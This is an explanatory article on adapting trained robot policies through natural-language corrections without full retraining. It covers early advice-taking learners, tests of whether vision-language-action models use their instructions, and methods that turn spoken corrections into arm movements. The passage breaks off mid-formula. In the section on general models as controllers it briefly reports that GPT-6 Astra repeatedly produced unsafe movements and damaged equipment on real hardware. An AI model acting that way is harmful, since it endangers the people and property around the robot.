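# Adapting a trained reinforcement learning policy through natural-language feedback, without full retraining

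## What does it mean to correct a trained policy in words?

A policy is the part of an AI system that chooses actions. In a robot, it is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs movements. Training it is often very expensive. Correcting a trained policy in words means changing its behavior by describing in an ordinary sentence what should be different, without retraining the network from the start.

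Suppose a robot arm has to put a bowl in the top drawer of a cabinet. It reaches for the right drawer, but the gripper closes a few centimetres above the handle, and the same thing happens on the next attempt. A person standing beside it says "further down". Another person could act on that remark alone, but the policy also needs to know how far down to move, when to start, how long to continue, and whether the remark applies to this attempt or to drawers in general. It also needs a way to turn the words into changes in the arm's movement, which a policy that has learned only to carry out tasks may not have.

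Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, report a very similar case in simulation. Their robot got stuck at a top drawer with a black bowl until the 13.3-second time limit ran out. When the correction "down, more" was applied for the first half second, the robot then finished the task by itself. The network's weights, the numbers that training sets, did not change.

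### Where a policy comes from

Imitation learning uses most of the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of a robot's arm and a drawer and whether the gripper is open. An action is what the agent does next. A reward is a number that scores the result. A policy is a function from states to actions, π: S → A, or more generally a rule π(a | s) that gives each action a probability. A real robot never has access to the full state, so its policy works from observations such as camera images. A rollout is one run of the policy from a starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

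*Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) uses the arcade game Frogger for its experiments. The state is the three-by-three patch of squares around the frog. The actions are up, down, left, right and staying put. The reward is +100 for reaching the far side, −10 for dying and −1 for any other move.

A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data by acting and collecting reward. It adjusts itself to maximise the sum r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning estimates the total reward, Q(s, a), that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. It updates the estimate after every step, and the finished policy picks the action with the highest value. Policy-gradient methods change the network's weights directly to make actions that led to better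 results than usual more probable. Both approaches need many attempts. Harrison and colleagues ran their Frogger agents for 5,000 to 25,000 episodes, which takes little time on a computer but would be very slow on a physical arm.

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the behaviour, usually by controlling the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded actions probable, by minimising −Σ log π_θ(a | o) over all the recorded pairs of observation o and action a. This formula contains no reward, and the network learns what the person did in each situation without learning what they were trying to achieve. Small errors can also carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger ones. *ROAD-VLA* (2026) points out that adaptation can be no better than the signal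 behind it, whether that signal is demonstrations or reward.

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how engineers build a VLA by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot movements. At time t, the VLA receives camera images, a written instruction and readings from the robot's joints. It returns an action chunk, a short run of actions [a(t), …, a(t+H−1)] that the robot carries out before the model receives new inputs. OpenVLA, an open model, was trained on 970,000 recorded episodes, and π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. When engineers adapt a VLA to a particular robot, the default is further imitation learning, though Kadam and Parsa note that reinforcement learning from a robot's own deployment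 has recently become practical.

Much of the evidence on verbal correction concerns policies that learned by imitation, even though the question arose in reinforcement learning. For most methods this makes no difference, because both kinds of policy turn observations into actions through weights and intermediate values. A method that adjusts the actions or rewrites the instruction works the same way however the weights were trained. Methods that work through the reward are the exception, because a policy trained purely by imitation has no reward to edit. Someone has to supply one, along with a planner or a learning algorithm that acts on it. Some policies are trained both ways. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, began with a VLA that had learned 130 simulated tasks from demonstrations and then undergone reinforcement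 learning on task success.

### How much retraining counts as "full"?

The phrase "without full retraining" covers quite different amounts of work, and it is best read as a scale.

At the low end, the policy's weights stay frozen, and the change comes from outside the network or from temporary interference with it while it runs. The drawer correction above works this way, adding a small push to the arm's motion and then stopping. *SteerAct* (2026) also leaves the weights unchanged but modifies the activations, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. Its guidance comes from rollouts labeled as successes or failures, not from words.

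Further along the scale, engineers leave the base policy unchanged and train something small to go with it. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train an editor that alters a pretrained policy's actions, using 112 tasks so that it can help with tasks it has not seen. An adapter is a small set of new weights inside the network that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed. Tcheng and Zhu used adapters with 8 to 384 trainable parameters on a frozen policy with seven billion, so even the largest adapter had only about one parameter for every 18 million in the policy. They trained the adapters on a numerical reward for carrying objects higher. Nobody gave the robot spoken feedback, though such a reward could stand for a request to carry things higher. Multiplying the adapter's values by some α between 0 and 1 moves the policy part of the way back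 towards the original, with no further training.

Fine-tuning one part of the system ranks higher still. Some robot policies have two levels, an upper one that chooses the next step in words ("open the drawer") and a lower one that moves the arm. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes a system by Shi and colleagues with this structure, in which a person's corrections feed into the upper level. Such a design allows the upper level to be retrained on those corrections while the motor skills stay unchanged.

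A further option, which all of these methods try to avoid, is to collect new demonstrations and train the whole network on them. This remains the default remedy. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) says that users have no other way to steer a black-box VLA and that most of them could never afford it. The point about cost is fair, but the claim that there is no other way is too strong, because Kwon and colleagues cite work from 2025 that steered frozen policies by choosing among the policy's own samples or by altering its activations.

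The scale measures how much of the network changes, which is a poor guide to how much the behaviour changes. One of Tcheng and Zhu's adapters, with only 256 trainable parameters, cut the success rate on eight tasks it wasn't trained on from 96% to 24% when they applied it at full strength. Adjusting the policy's actions directly changes no weights, but it can still drive the gripper into the table.

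### Kinds of utterance, and how long they hold

People say different kinds of things to a robot. An instruction names the task, as in "put the bowl in the top drawer", and normally comes before the robot moves. VLAs take one as input. A correction says how behaviour already under way should change, so "further down" only makes sense relative to the motion it corrects. A standing preference or constraint says how the robot should act in general, including in situations that may not have arisen yet. "Carry things higher" is a preference, while "No one pass to the goalie" is a constraint, taken from a set of soccer instructions that Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) assembled in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*. A critique comes after the attempt is over, as in this typical example from *A Few Words Go a Long Way*: "The grasp was too high, try picking it up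 from the rim". The second half of that critique is an instruction for the next attempt, which shows that the categories overlap in real speech.

A critique can only help later attempts, and a sentence has an advantage over a score because it can identify the mistake. A low reward signals that something went wrong somewhere in the rollout, and the learner has to work out where. Ling and Fidler (2017) made this argument in *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* and collected relevant data. They had people criticise computer-written captions for photographs, with remarks such as "There is a dog on a sidewalk, not a cat". In 2,999 cases, the person judged that some word or phrase needed replacing. About 89% of the remarks in those cases included the mistaken word, and the same share included the right one. Remarks averaged eight words across the whole collection.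 Captions are a favourable case, though, because the mistake is itself a word, which people can easily name. An error of three centimetres is much harder to describe as precisely.

Any utterance may apply for a moment, for the rest of the episode, to every attempt at the same task, or always. If somebody has bumped the cabinet, "further down" applies now. If the cabinet is lower than the ones in the training data, it applies to this task until somebody moves the cabinet. If the arm always reaches too high, it applies everywhere. The speaker seldom says which, and may not know. In 2004, Kuhlmann and colleagues drew a version of this distinction, between advice to take an action immediately and advice that attaches an action to a condition "henceforth".

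A system has to decide how long a correction applies. If the span is too short, the person has to keep repeating the same remark, and if it is too long, the arm keeps pressing down even at a drawer where the original height was right. Kwon and colleagues apply each correction to a whole task. A person watches one failure and writes one sentence, which the system reuses on other attempts at the same task. This suits a policy that fails in the same way every time. It helped least on a drawer-closing task where the robot failed differently from one attempt to the next.

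### Advice-taking before 2018

Researchers were giving advice to reinforcement learners long before VLAs existed. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer watch a Q-learner during training and make suggestions at any point, as long as the observer wrote them in a simple programming language. Nandivada (2000) reproduces a video game example in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on the conference version of the work, Maclin and Shavlik's *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994). In plain English, the advice is to move east, then north, if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The system turned each such program into extra units inside the neural network that estimated the value of each action, and later training refined the advice or gradually removed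 its effect.

In the experiments that Nandivada summarises, agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received a piece of advice, and trained for 2,000 more. Their average total reward was between 1.72 and 2.01, depending on the advice, against 1.32 for agents that trained for all 3,000 episodes without any. Final performance was about the same whether the advice came at the start or after 1,000 or 2,000 episodes. The observer could therefore give advice at any time, which is a large part of what people want from a correctable robot. But the observer had to be able to program, using terms such as "Near" and "Surrounded" already defined for the game, and the agent needed thousands more episodes to learn from the advice.

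Kuhlmann and colleagues wanted the advice to be in English. They built a language part and a learning part for such a system but had not yet connected them. For the first, they wrote English versions of 500 statements in CLANG, a formal language for coaching simulated soccer teams, and trained a parser to translate English into CLANG. The parser translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly. They tested the learning part with advice written directly in CLANG, using a game in which three players keep the ball from two opponents in a 20-metre square. Under one rule, the player with the ball should hold it if no opponent was within eight metres. Whenever a rule's condition was true, the system added 2.0 to the learner's estimated value for a recommended action, or subtracted 2.0 for a discouraged one. If the advice turned out to be bad, the learner could lower its own estimate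 until the bonus no longer mattered.

Three of their four rules helped, but the fourth, against passing along the edges of the field, did not help consistently. Giving several rules at once typically worked less well than giving one. The players needed ready-made actions (hold the ball, or pass to a particular teammate), a formal vocabulary for the field, and many hours of training with the advice in place from the start.

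Harrison and colleagues used language closer to ordinary speech. They had people play a game and describe their moves, with remarks like "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me". A translation network learned to connect these descriptions with situations and actions, and then served as a critic that could guide a new learner on unseen maps. The learner chose each action with a probability proportional to Pr_q(a) × Pr_lc(a), where the first factor came from its own experience and the second from the critic. The critic's influence faded as training went on. Learners with this help did better than learners without it, even when 40% of the descriptions came from a randomly chosen rule and so were often wrong.

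However, the descriptions in the experiment came from a grammar modelled on human remarks, not from people. The grammar generated them from the play of 1,000 agents trained for the purpose. Every learner still had to train for thousands of episodes on each map. The environment was a grid with five possible moves, and according to the paper, it would be much harder to tell which state or action a description refers to in a continuous environment.

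All three systems advised a learner that still had training ahead of it, and none could change the next movement of a finished policy. Ling and Fidler, looking back at the first two, judged that translating advice into formal programs could hardly scale to large action spaces and freer language. Large language models have since removed most of the translation problem, so the person no longer needs a special notation. Some methods still use one internally. Kwon and colleagues, for example, reduce each clause of a correction to four items (a dimension of movement, a direction, a size and a time window), but a language model fills them in. Many recent methods also take effect at once, without further learning. However, a frozen policy cannot discover that advice was bad and unlearn it, as the older learners could.

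### Where a sentence can enter

A correction in words can act on a trained policy at several points. Kwon and colleagues' method works on the actions, and they list other approaches that work through the prompt, the policy's samples and its activations. Others work through the reward. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a person's corrections to add, broaden or mask the features on which the robot's reward depends, and the robot then plans its movement again. The table shows how the correction "further down" is applied at each point.

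| Place | What "further down" turns into | What happens to the base policy's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A brief downward push on top of the arm's own motion | Nothing |
| Instruction | A new text input, such as "lower the gripper to the handle" | Nothing |
| Choice among samples | A reason to execute the lowest of several candidate movements | Nothing |
| Internal activations | A shift in the intermediate values that go with moving down | Nothing |
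| Reward or goal | A score that favours a lower gripper | Nothing if a planner pursues the score; some training if the policy must learn it |
| Small weight updates | Training that makes the arm reach lower from then on | They stay frozen beneath an adapter, or one part of them changes |

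## Why is a sentence hard to turn into continuous movement?

In some settings, a sentence can name an action exactly. In a text adventure, the command "open the mailbox" is itself the action. In the Frogger experiments of Harrison and colleagues, "go left" picks one of five options. Some robots that follow spoken directions through a building work similarly. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studied four navigation systems that move by choosing among forward, left, right and stop. "Turn left" matches one of these actions. The phrase doesn't specify how far to turn, but the designers set that in advance, with step sizes that differ between systems.

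A robot arm has no such list. In LIBERO, a widely used collection of 130 simulated tabletop tasks, each action consists of seven numbers, of which three move the hand, three rotate it and one works the gripper. The arm carries out 20 actions a second, so the failed 13.3-second attempt at the top drawer contained about 266 actions, or nearly 1,900 numbers. "Further down" gives the sign of one number in some of those actions, and the system has to get everything else from another source.

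### How much, and when?

A phrase like "a bit lower" doesn't specify a distance. It might mean two millimetres for a robot plugging in a cable and five centimetres for one putting a box on a shelf. The distance also depends on the machine, because controllers limit how far an arm can move in one step. Kwon and colleagues turned "slightly" into 0.3 to 0.5 of the controller's largest step, "more" into 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" into 0.8 to 1.0. They chose these ranges after a few trials in simulation, and a language model picks the exact value within the range. One "more" can therefore move the hand up to 60% farther than another. The same words would move the hand twice as far on a robot whose largest step is twice as long. The ranges could instead be learned from comparisons such as "a bit higher than last time", which other researchers use to learn rewards.

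People get round vague amounts by watching the result and saying "a bit more", but this only works if the system responds quickly. Suppose the gripper starts to close too high one second into a movement, and the person needs 1.2 seconds to notice, decide what to say and say "lower". At 20 actions a second, the error begins at action 20 and the word ends at action 44. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public settings of π0.5, the successor to π0, make the robot execute 50 actions before the policy receives new inputs. With these settings, a correction added to the instruction would first take effect after action 50, which is 30 actions and 1.5 seconds after the error began.

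By then the gripper has closed on nothing and is moving away. If the system applies "lower" to the current motion, it pushes the empty gripper towards the table. It has to work out that "lower" refers to what happened around action 20, and then either go back and repeat the grasp or save the remark for the next attempt.

Shorter action chunks reduce the wait. With ten actions per chunk, the policy gets new inputs every half second, and Ide and colleagues found that this also raised the success rates of five of the six models they tested on standard LIBERO tasks. But more frequent inputs can also make a policy fail. In another simulator, the model X-VLA succeeded in 94% of attempts with one type of arm when it executed 30 actions at a time, and in none when it executed five.

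Kwon and colleagues avoid the delay by having the person watch a failed attempt and then give the times in seconds. One of their corrections, "forward a little, down a little", applies from 2.6 to 2.8 seconds, which is only four actions. Nobody correcting the robot live with a 1.2-second delay could time a correction that precisely.

### Whose left, and which bowl?

The same instruction to move "left" may mean the speaker's left, the robot's or the camera's. If (1, 0) is straight ahead of the robot and (0, 1) is the robot's left, then left for a person facing the robot is (0, −1), and confusing the two reverses the movement. For a camera on the robot's left, looking across the table, left is (1, 0), and confusing it with the robot's left sends the hand at a right angle to the intended direction. A system can adopt one convention and tell its users, but people under time pressure may well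 forget it.

The frame of reference also affects which object the robot picks. Kwon and colleagues asked policies for "the middle bowl" among several identical ones, meaning the middle of the row on the table, but the policies took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. When asked for "the back bowl", meaning the one nearest the robot, the policies took the one on the left. A single annotator attributed roughly half of the failing instructions to such misreadings.

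Policies can ignore colour words, though these ought to be easier to follow because colours look the same from any side. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task that paired positions (top or bottom) with colours (red or blue) in combinations the policies had not seen. The words had some effect, since the policies' choices were not random. But the policies could default to an object in a prominent position, such as the top one, and ignore the colour in the instruction.

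Even when the direction and object are clear, people describe how the robot's hand should move, while its motors turn joints. Suppose the last 50 centimetres of an arm are horizontal and pivot at one end. Lowering the hand by a centimetre takes a turn of about 0.02 radians, or just over one degree. If the same segment points 60 degrees above horizontal, the turn must be about twice as large, and other joints have to cancel out the hand's sideways movement.

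Engineers have a standard solution to this problem. A matrix called the Jacobian, J(q), relates joint velocities q̇ to the hand's velocity ẋ when the joints are in position q: ẋ = J(q) q̇. Kwon and colleagues invert this relation on a real arm with seven joints, using q̇ = J†(q) ẋ, where J† is the pseudoinverse of J. Many combinations of joint velocities produce the same hand movement, and this formula gives the one with the smallest joint velocities overall. It does not account for whether the elbow will hit something. Converting hand velocity to joint velocities is still the easiest of the difficulties here, because the geometry of the arm is known and the conversion does not require guessing what the speaker meant.

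### Do policies use the instruction at all?

The obvious way to correct a VLA is to change its instruction, but that only works if the instruction affects the movement. Good scores on the standard LIBERO tasks are weak evidence that it does, because the policies have usually trained on the same tasks in nearly the same scenes. In the Object suite, for example, the robot has to pick up a named item. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the suite's ten tasks, the item is in the same place in all 50 starting positions. A policy could succeed on those tasks by recognising the scene and repeating the movement that goes with it.

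In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO tasks after altering the objects, positions, instructions, goals and surroundings. In one demonstration, they replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd". The robot made almost the same movement and went for the salad dressing. They give no success rate for this demonstration.

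In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on four LIBERO suites with the normal instruction and then with none. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | With instruction, average | None: Spatial | None: Object | None: Goal | None: Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
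| π0.5 | 96.9 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, did as well on the Object suite as it did with one, but all three policies did badly on Goal, where the ten tasks share one scene and differ only in their instructions. An earlier test by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found the same for the Object suite but reported a large drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% on Goal.

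The same problem appears when the instruction is missing from training as well. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained with the instructions hidden reached 44.6% on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that had them.

Changing the instruction is a harder test than deleting it. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 tasks that were possible in familiar LIBERO scenes but that the policies had not practised there. π0.5 completed the instructed task 13.2% of the time and the old task from training 60.9% of the time. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. The familiar object seems to attract the policy. When Fang and colleagues removed it from one group of scenes, π0.5's success on the new instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

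A more recent test by Ide and colleagues found the opposite. They gave each episode in the Goal suite the instruction of another task from the same suite. The models they tested did what the new instruction asked in 75.8 to 98.8% of episodes, and none ever did the original task. The difference probably comes from training. Policies trained on the Goal suite learn several tasks in one scene, so they have to use the instruction to choose between them. In Fang and colleagues' test, the policy had learned to do something in the scene other than what the instruction asked. If so, an instruction works well when it names a movement that the policy has practised in that scene. This is less encouraging for corrections, which usually ask for a movement that the policy has not yet learned to connect with an instruction.

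### Does the wording matter?

Fei and colleagues also reworded the instructions while keeping the tasks the same. Across ten policies, this lowered success rates by 14.0 to 49.7 percentage points, with an average of 25.3. Of the seven kinds of change they tried, including new camera angles and lighting, only one caused a smaller average drop. They suspected that rewording had a relatively small effect because the policies made little use of the words, and ran the blank test to check.

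Rewording can be mild or severe. According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), LIBERO-PRO changes "pick up the mug" to "grab the mug", while LIBERO-Plus may call a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". Newer policies handle even severe rewording better, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success on the language part of LIBERO-Plus. But a high score there could mean either that a policy understands the new wording or that it can complete the task without using the instruction.

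The LIBERO-Para benchmark makes the second explanation less likely, because it uses the Goal suite, where the words matter. Of the benchmark's 4,092 paraphrases, 2,963 reword both the action and the object, according to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that models that succeed on 97 to 99% of the original instructions succeed on only 46 to 76% of the paraphrases, though its own model reaches 81.1%. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) finds a similar range across open models, 51 to 82%. The model that best handled the mostly visual changes in LIBERO-Plus ranked only fourth on paraphrases, so robustness to visual changes does not guarantee robustness to rewording.

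Changing a word or two in an instruction can greatly change how often a policy succeeds. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a stove in every attempt when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of attempts when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" in another instruction lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points. They compared 426 pairs of phrases without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the 98-point gap for the stove, measured over 50 attempts per phrase, is too large to explain that way.

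The effect of wording depended heavily on training. On tasks that π0.5 had been fine-tuned on, convoluted wording cut the success rate from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, the standard, natural and convoluted wordings all gave about 50%, though Watts and Cui reached 66% by searching for the best phrase for each task. This largely fits the idea that the policy treats instructions as labels, since an unfamiliar label can only lower performance if the policy has learned a familiar one.

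Adding irrelevant words to an instruction can lower a policy's success rate. Ide and colleagues added two neutral words to the instructions for the Object suite, and success fell by 31.8 points for a small VLA called SmolVLA and by 76.0 points for a version of it with extra training. Both models had followed the swapped instructions in the Goal suite. A policy that follows instructions can therefore still fail when harmless words are added, which is a problem for anyone who wants to append a correction. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) respond to this unpredictability with a system that rewrites instructions only when it predicts a benefit.

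### Corrections about how to move

Most of these tests concern what the robot should do, but a correction often concerns how it should do it. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on five VLAs with a simulated arm. They gave videos of failed attempts, along with details from the simulator, to a general-purpose vision-language model, which wrote a correction of one or two sentences for each failure. Of the 50 corrections they checked by hand, 44 fitted what had gone wrong.

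They then reran each failure from the same starting position in three ways: with the correction added to the instruction, with a reversed correction (such as up instead of down), and with no correction but a new random seed. The three general-purpose VLAs had 390 failures in total. Their reruns succeeded 12.8% of the time with the correction, 11.8% with the reversed correction, and 28.2% with only a new seed.

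The comparison with the plain retry is not quite fair, because the retry used a new seed while both kinds of correction reused the seed that had already failed. Comparing the two corrections with each other avoids this problem. If the policies had made good use of the advice, reversing it should have made a clear difference.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the hand moved further in the stated direction when given the correction than when given its opposite. It did in about 53% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, react strongly to directional words. Both findings can be true, because a word can change a movement a lot without changing it in the right direction.

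Park and colleagues suspected the training data. Robot datasets usually attach one sentence to a whole demonstration, so the words stay the same while the arm reaches, grasps and lifts. They trained the policies further on 272,662 sentences describing shorter segments, such as a movement to the left. The hand then moved in the correct direction in about 84% of cases.

However, task success did not rise consistently, and the improvement did not carry over to less familiar requests. In one test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot and the instruction said which side was open. In every successful attempt, the hand passed over the barrier instead of going around it. These experiments used one type of arm, short tasks and corrections written by a model, so people's own corrections might produce different results. Still, the 84% suggests that training can teach policies what "left"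 and "down" mean.

### General models as robot controllers

If VLAs are weak at language, a stronger language model could control the robot instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tried this in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* with three general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. None of the models had been trained on the tasks, which came from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. At each turn, the model received three camera images, the positions of the hands and a text history, then output a new target position for one or both hands. Ordinary planning software turned the target into joint movements.

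GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, reached 19.34%. With the same controls as Astra, GPT-5.5 reached only 0.88% and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92%, so the set-up alone does not explain Astra's result. The comparison with trained policies somewhat favours the language models, since only they received a written description of each task and its scoring.

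The average hides a large difference between types of task. On open-ended tasks, where the robot has to interpret a request or a picture, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.0% of attempts and DM0.5 in 2.1%. On precision tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 4.0% and DM0.5 in 16.8%. GPT-6 Astra stacked blocks according to a spoken-style description in 40% of attempts, while no trained policy exceeded 2.7%. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best trained policy did in 59.3% of attempts. Some tasks did not fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts at a block-pushing task called push_T, compared with 0.7% for the best trained policy, and it never succeeded at tic-tac-toe.

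Many of the model's failures were errors of amount or timing. Zhang and colleagues describe wrong lift heights, wrong approach angles and badly timed corrections, even in attempts where the model seemed to have understood the task. It also missed an object moving past on a conveyor belt. Part of the reason may be that each movement runs to its end before the model sees new images. Zhang and colleagues could not tell how much the controls contributed to the failures and how much was due to gaps in the model's understanding of physics.

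The model could sometimes detect and correct its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues took eight pick-up scenes that it had already solved and secretly reversed the direction of the coordinate axes, a severe version of the left-right problem. The model still succeeded in four, and in one of these it wrote that it had forward and back reversed. When they shifted every movement by about ten centimetres in a random direction, it succeeded in three of the eight, correcting itself after each miss.

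These tests do not show how well the model would take advice from a person, because nobody corrected it in words. Its grasp of language suggests that it would understand "a bit lower" better than most VLAs do, but that would not ensure that it moved lower by the right amount. Zhang and colleagues stopped the trials on real hardware after the model repeatedly produced unsafe movements and damaged equipment.

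## Can the sentence be translated straight into actions?

If a policy makes little use of the words in its instruction, a correction can bypass its language input. A separate program, usually a language model, turns the sentence into movements, so "further down" lowers the hand whether or not the policy has learned what "down" means. The policy still produces its own actions, so the system also needs a way to handle them. It can replace them for a while, add something to them, or let a person steer while the words determine what the steering does.

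### Replacing the policy's actions for a while

*RE-MOVE* (Chakraborty, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2023) describes a wheeled robot that asks for help when it meets something unfamiliar, then follows the answer instead of its policy. The robot uses LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. A tablecloth that hangs to the floor stops the laser just as a wall would. A person can see that the robot could drive through the cloth, and can tell it to.

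The paper presents its method as a way to adapt reinforcement learning policies, but the robot's policy learned by imitation. A human expert drove a simulated robot to goals up to 20 metres away, and the policy learned to reproduce the expert's speeds and turns. These drives had no obstacles, so any obstacle in a later test is new to the policy.

The robot therefore needs a measure of unfamiliarity, and indecision alone won't do. A policy that gives two moves equal probability may just be at a junction where both routes are good. Chakraborty and colleagues get round this by using an ensemble, a group of models that learned from the same demonstrations but differ slightly. Suppose there are K models, model k gives the possible actions the probabilities p_k, and p̄ is the average of all these predictions. The entropy H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) is 0 when one action is certain and 1 bit when two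 actions are equally likely. The measure is then

I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k),

the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The paper's final formula has the two terms in the wrong order, which would make the result negative, but its earlier breakdown of the total is correct.

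In an ensemble of two, both models give "up" and "right" a probability of one half each at the junction. Their average is the same, so both terms equal 1 bit and I is 0. In front of a strange obstacle, one model may be certain of "up" and the other of "right". The average is again half and half, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is 0, so I is 1 bit. The robot should ask for help only in the second case.

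In a simple grid world, the ensemble was a random forest of 500 decision trees. For policies that worked from images, Chakraborty and colleagues ran one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and the uncertainty rose by a factor of 10 to 50 when the robot came close to an obstacle. A change-point detection algorithm monitors the uncertainty for a shift in its pattern and triggers the question when it finds one.

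This signal depends heavily on what the policy observes. When the grid-world policy received a complete map, its uncertainty was highest at the start, far from the obstacle, and dropped briefly when the robot got close. With a map that showed new obstacles only at short range, the uncertainty also jumped in places where nothing was wrong, and the robot asked needless questions. The signal was reliable only when the policy received a small patch of its surroundings and its distance to the goal.

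The person answers in ordinary language, and ChatGPT turns the answer into a list of moves. Its prompt defines four moves by number: 0 for up, 1 for right, 2 for down and 3 for left. When an answer asked for two moves up, one left and then as many down as up, ChatGPT produced [0, 0, 3, 2, 2]. The robot carries out the list, then goes back to following its policy toward the original goal. Because the policy has not changed, the robot will have to ask again at the next tablecloth.

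Chakraborty and colleagues tested the system on a real robot in three indoor scenes. They compared it with the same policy running without help and with the Dynamic Window Approach, a classical planner that steers around whatever the laser detects. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Scene | Policy alone | Policy with a person's answers | Classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open paths between obstacles | 40 | 100 | 100 |
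| Open paths, plus a table with a long cloth | 30 | 90 | 100 |
| No way through except under the cloth-covered table | 10 | 80 | 0 |

The paper's main claim is a gain of up to 80% in reaching the goal. That figure matches the gain over the classical planner in the third scene, where the planner never succeeded because it treated the cloth as solid. The fairer test of the feedback is a comparison with the same policy without help, which showed gains of 60, 60 and 70 percentage points. In the first two scenes, the classical planner did at least as well as the policy with feedback, and it needed no human help. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the lower success rate in the second scene to errors in the uncertainty estimate and in the translation from words to moves.

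They also report paths up to 13.5% shorter. This matches the second scene, where the robot with help travelled an average of 1.134 times the straight-line distance to the goal, compared with 1.311 times for the planner. But these averages include failed attempts. The policy alone averaged 0.863 times the straight-line distance because many of its runs ended before they reached the goal.

The paper does not state the number of trials. All the success rates are multiples of ten, which would fit ten trials per scene, and the difference between 90% and 100% would then be a single run. The gains from feedback are too large to be explained by one or two runs, but the robot's own contribution was to notice when it needed help. The person recognised the cloth, chose the route and listed the moves, so somebody operating the robot by remote control might have done just as well.

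### When should the robot ask?

*Language-guided Robust Navigation for Mobile Robots in Dynamically-changing Environments* (Simons, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger for requesting help that needs no ensemble. The robot follows a planned path across a known map and recalculates the path five times a second. If the new path's length differs from the old one's by more than 25%, perhaps because somebody has closed a door, the robot asks a person what to do. The person names places to pass through. The system scores every cell of the map by how well its appearance fits each description, picks the best matches and joins them by the shortest route.

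In simulation, this trigger worked in every trial on five of six routes. On the sixth, it failed in 20% of trials because the path lengthened too gradually for any single comparison to reach 25%. On another route, the robot reached its goal but took a long detour because a second place on the map also fitted the person's description. A follow-up question would probably have prevented this, and Simons and colleagues plan to add one.

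Neither trigger would help much with the robot arm that closes its gripper a few centimetres above a drawer handle. The arm's planned path doesn't suddenly change, and an ensemble of policies that learned from the same demonstrations may agree on the wrong height, so there would be no disagreement to detect. A person still has to watch the robot to catch errors like this.

### Adding a push to the policy's actions

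CorrectVLA, the method that Kwon and colleagues used on the stuck drawer, relies on a person in this way. Unlike RE-MOVE, it leaves the policy running and adds a small movement to the policy's own.

A language model breaks each correction into a dimension, a direction, a size and a time window. The dimension can be one of the three axes of movement, one of the three rotations, or the gripper. The direction is +1 or −1, and the size word becomes a number within a fixed range. Direction times size gives a signed strength w between −1 and 1. For action dimension d at time t, the corrected action is

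a′(t, d) = a(t, d) + Σ w_k φ_k(t),

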